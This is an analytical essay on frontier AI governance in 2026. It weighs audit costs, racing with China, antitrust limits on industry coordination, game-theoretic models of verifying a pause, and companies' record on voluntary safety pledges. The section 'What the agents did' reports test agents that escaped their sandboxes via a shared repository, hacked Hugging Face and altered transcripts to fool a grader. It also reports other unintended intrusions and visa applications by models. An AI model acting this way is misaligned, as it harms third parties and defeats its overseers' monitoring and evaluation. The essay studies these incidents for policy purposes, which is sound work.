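A law can exempt the smallest companies, but revenue is a poor measure of a start-up trying to reach the frontier, because it spends its investors' money long before it has many customers. If it can pay $1 billion to train a model, the $5 million audit adds half a percent to the bill, and the $200 million contract adds a fifth. The audit would hardly stop anyone, but the contract might. Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, his worry will become more serious, because the same audit will take up more of a newcomer's budget.

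Amodei has answered that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). This is true but incomplete, and he has argued repeatedly that rules should spare small companies that are not at the frontier, according to Lawfare. Critics also point to his interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But someone with a stake in the outcome can still propose a good rule, and a legislator can use a table like the one above to work out who would pay for it.

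### Delay and the race with China

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever won in the technology would win overall. Amodei thinks that American companies shouldn't slow down alone while Chinese ones keep going. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what counts as leading, including in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He thinks that a small advantage in models wouldn't necessarily lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

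How much a review slows a developer down depends on what the developer may do while it waits. Suppose an American company is 30 weeks ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, officials take four weeks to review each new model, and nobody slows the rival down.

If the company can keep building its next model during the review, each model reaches the public four weeks later, and the company's lead in released models falls from 30 weeks to 26 and stays there. If the company can't use the new model for research until the review ends, and its research depends on that model, each review delays the next generation by another four weeks. The rival then catches up at about the eighth model, after around three years at 21 weeks per model, including the review. With six-month reviews, the second would put the company behind.

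The 30-week lead is hypothetical, and a shorter one would run out sooner. One real delay came in June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. That would be about a tenth of a 30-week lead. A thief who copied the finished model would erase the whole lead in a day, so a rule that makes developers guard their models could protect the lead better than no rule.

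Amodei's position on China has a timing problem. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and expects a wider American lead over the next three to five years to make Beijing readier to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, years before the US would have that stronger bargaining position. His partial answer is to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and required testing of powerful models before release. These don't require China to accept a lower place in the race.

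### Rules for things that are hard to define

Another argument for restraint is that lawmakers don't yet know what to forbid. Many bills treat AI as a fixed technology, as Lawfare points out, and their definitions may miss the next generation of models.

The hardest term to define is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what such a law would prohibit. An engineer might ask a coding agent to speed up a script that loads training data, then the next day ask it to try 400 training recipes overnight and keep the best. The first job looks like ordinary programming and the second like self-improvement, but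 both help produce the next model sooner.

A drafter could avoid the term by regulating access:

> Before a developer lets a model change the code that trains its successor, it must run a fixed set of tests on that model and keep the results for an inspector.

An inspector could check this against the company's access logs without deciding what counts as self-improvement. The rule would still create a lot of work for developers. Coding models already do this kind of work, so developers would have to test nearly every new model and repeat the tests after updates. Lorica finds such a requirement more practical than a ban, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough.

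Lorica thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and would rather use existing laws. But he supports security standards for training, monitoring of agents, reports of serious incidents, and independent evaluators who can see internal models. He also accepts short delays to finish safety tests. A sceptic of regulation can therefore still accept much of what another government would need to check a promise. Lorica is most doubtful about attempts to control the pace of research.

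Amodei does not think every early rule would have been wise either. He writes that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Both men would wait for evidence, but they disagree about how much of it the events of 2026 provided.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed environments from which a program cannot reach other computers. According to The American Conservative, they communicated through a software repository that the sandboxes shared, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. The evaluation nonprofit METR investigated and reported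 in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the grader worked.

There were similar incidents elsewhere. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The models read public information and compromised nothing, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

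These incidents are limited evidence for regulation. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei concedes that the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack was minimal. OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model would act when helping someone with a spreadsheet. The companies also published what went wrong. Existing law already applies to some extent, since the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others under its consumer protection powers.

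But a duty to report helps only if the developer is also watching its agents, and OpenAI was not the first to notice this attack. According to OpenAI's incident report and press coverage, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it. Under the hypothetical reporting clause for the United States and China, the 24 hours would have started no earlier than July 20, a week after the attack ended.

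The models were also still inside the company, so a rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not have covered them. Even the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations and incident reports for the riskiest general-purpose models, generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a sale, according to Stijn Huijts of the law firm Geradin Partners. A country could therefore have a long AI law that gives no protection against this kind of accident, which a short law on laboratory security would address directly.

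### "Pacing the frontier"

More than 1,100 people signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The statement argues that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace.

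These people know the technology well, and many of them could grow rich from it, so it is telling that they want a way to slow it down. Their view is weaker evidence about when the danger will come, since they have no more experience than anyone else of systems that don't yet exist. The public is uneasy too. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

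Amodei's essay goes further than the statement. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
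3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models more reliable. He doesn't estimate by how much, and the benefit would depend on what researchers learned. He considers a halt to development neither feasible nor desirable.

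Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Of the three, this step is the most useful for verification, because an evaluator working in the company's office can see training runs and internal models that someone testing only the finished product would not. It is also light in scope and stringency, though the checking is thorough. A foreign government would still want to know who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. An official in Beijing would probably raise this connection, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong.

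Others think the plan requires too little. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's standard of good practice "still woefully inadequate" and argues that the company, by racing to set an example, makes everyone else race too.

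### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The second step could be illegal. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Three developers can share a method for keeping agents inside a sandbox without harming their customers. But if they agree to release no new model before June, customers wait longer for a better product, and none of the companies risks losing them to the other two. A cartel works the same way, even if these companies are sincerely worried about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) lists restricted output, divided markets and shared information as the main antitrust concerns.

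Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver was meant to let the companies discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, the part of their cooperation most likely to break the law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Several antitrust experts agreed that the law already allows coordination against catastrophic risks, and pointed to official guidance that permits companies to share cyber security information. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

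Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because talking about safety is different from agreeing on a date. An article in Lawfare suggests that, to allow safety discussions, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would need no new law and would remove much of the uncertainty. A coordinated pause is harder, and another Lawfare article treats it as the most acute form of the problem. European law draws a similar line. Huijts thinks companies could discuss common safety standards if these didn't keep new competitors out, but an agreement to limit output or protect incumbents would face legal trouble.

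Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that a few companies with the same commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has a commercial interest too, but a private agreement would exclude him from the negotiations. A public law would at least let him argue his case to legislators.

It would also make most of the waiver unnecessary. If Congress limited the pace of research, companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't have to make a deal with one another. Amodei himself calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those that would never join voluntarily. The Trump administration, however, distrusts the waiver and prefers companies to police themselves, so a company that wants to slow down has to do it alone and hope that its competitors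 follow.

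## When a promise is worth keeping

Like a company, a government that holds back on AI has to hope its rivals do the same. Whether it can rely on them depends on what they would gain by breaking their word. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work this out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose between pausing work on stronger AI models and racing ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns numbers to such a choice. The points here are multiplied by ten to avoid decimals. A country gets 10 points if it avoids catastrophe. Control of the technology is worth another 40, which the two countries split equally if they both pause or both race. If only one races, it gets all 40. A country loses 8 points by racing and 2 by pausing. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe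 is 90% if both pause, 80% if one races and 60% if both do. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and doesn't claim to have estimated them.

A country that races alone can therefore expect 0.8 × 50 − 8 = 32 points. The table gives the American score first in each cell.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 25, 25 | 6, 32 |
| The US races | 32, 6 | 10, 10 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 32 by racing and 25 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 10 by racing and 6 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 10 each, although each would get 25 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because an American president certain that China would pause would have even more to gain from racing.

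Now suppose that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 60% whether one country races or both do.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US pauses | 25, 25 | 4, 22 |
| The US races | 22, 4 | 10, 10 |

The United States now does better by pausing if China pauses, with 25 points rather than 22, but still does better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Pausing is the better choice for a country that trusts the other side enough. If t is the chance that China pauses, the United States expects 25t + 4(1 − t) from pausing and 22t + 10(1 − t) from racing, so it should pause when t is more than two-thirds.

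In a stag hunt, checking only has to make each government two-thirds sure that the other will keep its promise, and neither needs to threaten anything. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would race even if it were certain the other wouldn't, so checking works only if it leads to a penalty that makes racing unattractive. An official who thinks the situation is a stag hunt could therefore be content with visits and shared test results, while one who thinks it is a prisoner's dilemma would want inspectors and sanctions.

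If the danger were greater still, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if either country raced, each would do better to pause no matter what the other did, so they would hardly need a promise.

### Which game the AI race resembles

People who want their country to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoff table behind their argument and then disputes it, arguing that racing adds to the danger and makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They start from the beliefs that a machine far more capable than people would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, which might lead Washington to race. If both are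 true, they argue, a race risks war between great powers and loss of control over the machine, so a state that puts survival first should prefer to cooperate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both countries no matter which one caused it, so the harm cancels out of each country's decision, and they race however terrible the catastrophe would be. This is plausible for a government that thinks its rival will build the system regardless, because its own pause would reduce the danger very little. It is less plausible if a second racer adds much to the danger, or if one country's pause makes the other's more likely.

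*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either view can be correct. The model has two states, one ahead of the other, and varies the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, and the harm from losing control of it. Both states race when that harm is low enough, and both pause when it is high enough. In between, they sometimes face a stag hunt, and sometimes the leader pauses while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier.

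Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. But a poll of American voters is weak evidence of how much Xi fears it, and his opinion matters more to the outcome.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern for two profit-seeking companies, and think it might apply to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster becomes possible when the best AI system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They compare two simple strategies, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk both are stable, so two companies with the same incentives could end up doing either. A promise without legal force could do the most good at these intermediate levels, by giving each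 company a reason to expect restraint from the other.

Racing can also make each developer less careful. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams competing to build a transformative AI system each decide how much care to take. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but encourages the others to do the same, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that would be just as happy for a rival to win cares only that the winner is safe, whereas one that gets nothing from a rival's victory has more reason to take risks.

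Roussel and colleagues point out that in Armstrong's model, teams that know too much about one another's progress may skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams make a single decision, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep responding to each other. So two governments that plan to exchange test scores would do well to agree first on what each will do if the scores are alarming.

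### The price of cheating

Let G be what a country gains by cheating, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. On average the cheat ends up with G − pL, so keeping the promise pays when

p × L > G.

Suppose G is 10 and L is 50. Then p must be more than 10/50, or 0.2. If inspectors would catch only one cheat in twenty, p is 0.05 and L must be more than 10/0.05, or 200. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for weak inspection, but only if the cheat believes the other government would impose it. Few governments would cut off all trade with a large partner over one undeclared training run.

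Inspections can't raise p, the chance of catching a cheat, above 1, so they can't deter cheating on their own when the gain from it, G, exceeds the loss from being caught, L. If G is 100 and L is 50, a state that is certain to be caught still comes out 50 points ahead. A government that thinks a lead in AI would be decisive may see its choice this way, because a country that had won for good would have little to fear from sanctions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that states will spend billions of dollars evading the checks.

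The solution is to catch the cheat before it gains anything. If discovery also removes the gain, the cheat gets G only when it escapes, and keeping the promise is the better choice when pL is more than (1 − p)G. With G at 100 and L at 50, p must then be more than two-thirds, which is demanding but not impossible. The model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) works this way for developers, because those found ignoring safety lose their customers and earn nothing. But a state keeps what it learned from a secret training run even after the run is discovered, so inspectors have to find the run early.

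Gan calculates the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating. In his prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 25 points for honesty, 32 for cheating successfully, and 10 if inspectors catch it cheating in time. Successful cheating therefore gains 7 points over honesty, while getting caught loses 22 points compared with success, so inspectors need a 7/22 chance, or about 32%, of catching a cheat in time. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The deterrent works only on a government that makes the same calculation and gets a similar answer.

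In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader, so inspectors have up to 12 months to notice. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, the same secret programme would take less than six months, even though neither country's best model had changed. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they would cost more than the pause is worth. Halving their cost would extend this to about 32 months. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research would instead extend it to between 25 and 26 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries. The exact timings depend on Gan's chosen inputs, but the trend seems plausible as long as data centres keep growing. When the two countries are equally capable and any lead is decisive, Gan finds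 that no finite amount of monitoring is enough.

Checking can also lower G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a cheat who expects early discovery can't expect to build a large lead. A country could still leave the agreement openly and start racing with the chips it has. But if the other side learned of this almost at once, the country would benefit only if it could gain a decisive advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours.

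In Gan's game, the penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. In one scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching its rival cheating. The more a government fears a race, the less it can deter cheating by threatening to race again. It would need a different penalty that it could impose without endangering itself, such as a ban on chip sales.

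### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse an honest country. Let q be the chance that they do. An honest country now loses qL on average, so honesty pays only when

(p − q) × L > G.

If G = 10 and L = 50 again, and inspectors catch 30% of cheats but wrongly accuse 5% of honest countries, the left side is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. That is more than G, so honesty is still the better choice. If they wrongly accuse 15%, the left side falls to 7.5 and cheating becomes the better choice, because a country that may well be penalized even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that every finding is true.

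With one inspection a year, even a tolerable false-alarm rate of 5% makes an honest country lose an average of 2.5 points a year, and it may decide that the agreement isn't worth it. Heavier penalties make each mistake worse. If inspectors catch 5% of cheats and wrongly accuse 1% of honest countries, the penalty has to exceed 250 points, so an innocent country loses more than 25 times as much from one false accusation as it could have gained by cheating.

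When cheating is rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a country cheats in 5 years out of 100, and inspectors catch it in 60% of those years but also raise an alarm in 5% of the honest ones. They would raise 3 true alarms and nearly 5 false ones. A rival that resumed the race at the first alarm would probably destroy a working agreement. It should ask for an explanation and look again, but this takes time. In Gan's example, a two-month delay before the leader can restart moves the last workable date from about month 19 to month 11.

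### Inspection that reveals too much

Governments usually don't let inspectors see everything, even though doing so would help catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

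In a simplified and entirely invented version for AI, an agreement to pause is worth 15 points to China, G is 10 and L is 50. American inspectors therefore need more than a 20% chance of catching a secret training run. China can offer three levels of access.

| What inspectors may see | Chance of catching a secret run | Cost to China of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres from the outside | 5% | 0 |
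| Electricity meters and chip counts | 15% | 4 |
| Training logs and code | 40% | 20 |

Inspecting buildings and meters doesn't deter cheating, and opening the logs would expose secrets worth more to China than the pause. So the two countries don't agree, even though both would prefer a pause that both kept. A new method that caught 25% of secret runs and exposed only 6 points' worth of secrets would make an agreement possible.

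Coe and Vaynman find that when inspectors learn nothing else of military value, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side sees the cheating begin and responds as it would have without an agreement, so the cheat gains nothing it couldn't have had without one. This is consistent with the case where G exceeds L, because there the cheat gets a head start before anyone responds. How well the result applies to AI depends on how quickly inspectors could recognise a forbidden run. Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms.

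The conflict between transparency and security is probably worst for things that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and in states that keep a lot secret. Warships, for example, are easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI has something in common with both, since a large data centre is hard to hide but a forbidden training run inside it may look like ordinary business. An inspector who reads a rival's code to measure a training run could also bring home its training methods, which are valuable in themselves. Better technology won't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that tools that make monitoring more effective can also make espionage more effective.

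### Promises that ask for little

Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by promising less. States generally keep their international agreements, and by the 1990s scholars of the managerial school had concluded that fear of punishment is a minor reason. In their view, most breaches come from unclear treaties, weak administrations or economic and social upheaval, and the remedy is consultation, technical help and openness. Retaliation harms the state that uses it and can start a long series of reprisals.

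In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply with a story about a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has made no cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign, and may choose only those they would find easy to keep.

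Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two countries that charge each other 100% tariffs. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods after a breach is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and require longer suspensions. Even if any breach ended the deal forever, the largest cut they could sustain would be about 37%. The punishment must take away at least as much as the cheating state gained, whether or not it is fair or matches the harm done.

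The evidence on real treaties is mixed. Downs and colleagues found that many arms agreements required little, and that enforcement of trade rules grew stronger as the rules became more demanding. They also admit that some treaties from the end of the Cold War cut weapons deeply without provisions for enforcement, but they hesitate to count these as exceptions because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing. This is reasonable, though it makes their theory harder to refute.

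Before Anthropic signed the White House accord, it had already promised to admit outside evaluators. If it hires an external auditor on time, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed its behaviour.

A shallow or non-binding promise can still be the better choice. Hard law is precise, legally binding, and lets a third party interpret and apply it. Soft law relaxes one or more of these features. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) notes that scholars have used the concept for years without reaching consensus about it. Soft law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty, lets states with different interests compromise, and leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop. In the compliance condition, vague wording lowers p because a breach is hard to prove, and the lack of agreed penalties usually lowers L. Soft law should therefore work best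 when G is small, or as a temporary measure while the parties find out how large G is. A temporary measure is attractive for frontier AI because the technology changes so fast.

Minimal guardrails between the United States and China can hold where both countries already want the result. Suppose they agree to keep their models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. An epidemic could spread to either country, so neither government has much to gain from breaking the promise. A short statement with hardly any inspection might be enough, and it could do some good, for instance by leading officials to compare tests. But ten years of perfect compliance wouldn't show that either country would obey a limit on the size of training runs, because obeying that limit would mean giving up something it wanted.

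With a limit like that, light checking provides very little evidence of compliance. Suppose American officials think there is an even chance that China is secretly exceeding it. If inspectors who would catch only 5% of secret runs find nothing, the officials should still put the chance at about 49%. If the inspectors would catch 90% and find nothing, the officials should lower it to about 9%. They would then be about 91% confident that China is complying, well above the two-thirds confidence that the United States needed in the stag hunt.

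## Whether companies keep voluntary pledges

Most of what the Trump administration could tell another government about the safety of American models depends on companies keeping promises that federal law does not require them to keep. AI companies have made such promises to governments since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how well they keep them.

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge is often unlikely to be caught, and loses little if it is. Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test each new model for a month, then skips the test to launch before a rival. The experts know, but they have probably signed a confidentiality agreement. If a journalist finds out, the company may lose some customers and a few disappointed employees, but it pays no fine. Another developer might still run the test because, for example, it sells to banks that ask about security.

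### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They also promised to share information about risks, label computer-generated sound and images, and protect their unreleased model weights. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.)

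The original commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. A company whose new model only equalled GPT-4 could therefore have argued that its promise to test didn't apply. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

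*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on how well they kept the commitments, which nobody had set up a way to monitor. The researchers divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might leak a model. They then searched what each company itself had published by the end of 2024 for proof that it met each item. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

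The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Companies scored much higher on some promises than on others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
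| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for the full list of risks | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its models' abilities, which it would want to advertise anyway, and belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which companies keep the promises that require little of them.

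The highest-scoring commitment, labelling generated sound and images, averaged 92%, but that includes full marks for companies that made no such content. The eight that did averaged 84%. The lowest-scoring commitment was protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because they score Palantir zero in the first count and give it full marks in the second. In both counts, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point.

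A company that scores zero may still have kept its pledge. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone trying to steal them. But some companies described their protections in general terms, so the others probably could have too.

A point doesn't prove much either, because it is based on the company's own account. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues did reject some claims, however. They gave Salesforce no point for paying outsiders who find security flaws, because the company hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

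The scores measure how much outsiders can tell about whether companies kept their pledges, and an official in Beijing would have had roughly the same documents. The scores don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company may have planned to test its models anyway.

Companies' statements about their intentions are also a poor guide. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 signatories whether they would stick to the pledges they had made to Biden. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic declined to comment. In the study, which uses evidence through the end of 2024, Inflection scored 37% and Anthropic 80%.

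### Seoul and the promise to pause

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to say in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

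These promises were better designed than the 2023 ones because anyone could see on the day of the Paris summit whether a company had published a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had published one, out of the 20 that had signed by then. That majority included most of the leading American developers but no Chinese companies. The other signatories suffered no formal penalty.

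Publishing a framework is much easier than obeying one. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version without that commitment took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

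The argument makes sense if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Another government could reasonably conclude that a similar pledge from any company will last only until a rival gets close.

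To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of quietly ignoring its promise. However, the new condition is hard to check, because an outsider would need to compare a developer's unreleased models with those of its competitors to know whether it has a significant lead.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, includes some measures that the companies were already taking or had promised to take, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Some of the accord's four clauses would be easier to check than others.

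Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, which names cyber security, biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

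The clause applies during training as well as after release, so it covers unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face. But it is unclear what would count as a breach. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that the White House's AI task force took its first "action" in October 2026, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. If "ensure" means such things must never happen, any similar incident after the signing breaks the accord. If it requires only reasonable controls, the company could say it kept its word but the controls failed.

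None of the four clauses mentions the theft of model weights, although this was the weakest item in the 2023 record. Meta and Nvidia, which signed both sets of promises, scored zero on it.

Under the accord, each company promises to "empower" an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure any problems are fixed. How much this helps depends on whether the team can stop a launch, because a company can ignore employees who see the danger. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cyber security months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord doesn't state whether the new teams may delay a model without an executive's permission.

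Signatories pledge that an independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is probably the most useful clause, because it brings in someone who doesn't work for the company. By the end of 2024, the five signatories that had also made the 2023 commitments had all published evidence of outside experts attacking their models to find weaknesses. An audit would instead check the company's controls, such as whether its alarms went off when a tester tried to make a model explain how to culture a pathogen, and who responded.

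The phrase "as intended" limits what a clean report would mean. Suppose a company intends its monitoring system to review 1% of its agents' actions, and the system does so. The auditor can truthfully report that the system operates as intended, even though nobody reviews the other 99%.

The board committee of independent directors that receives the reports must also ensure that the company fixes any problems. Directors have legal duties to the company and can question its chief executive, which a safety engineer may be afraid to do. Their independence is limited at a company with a controlling shareholder, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and can replace the board.

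### The December deadlines

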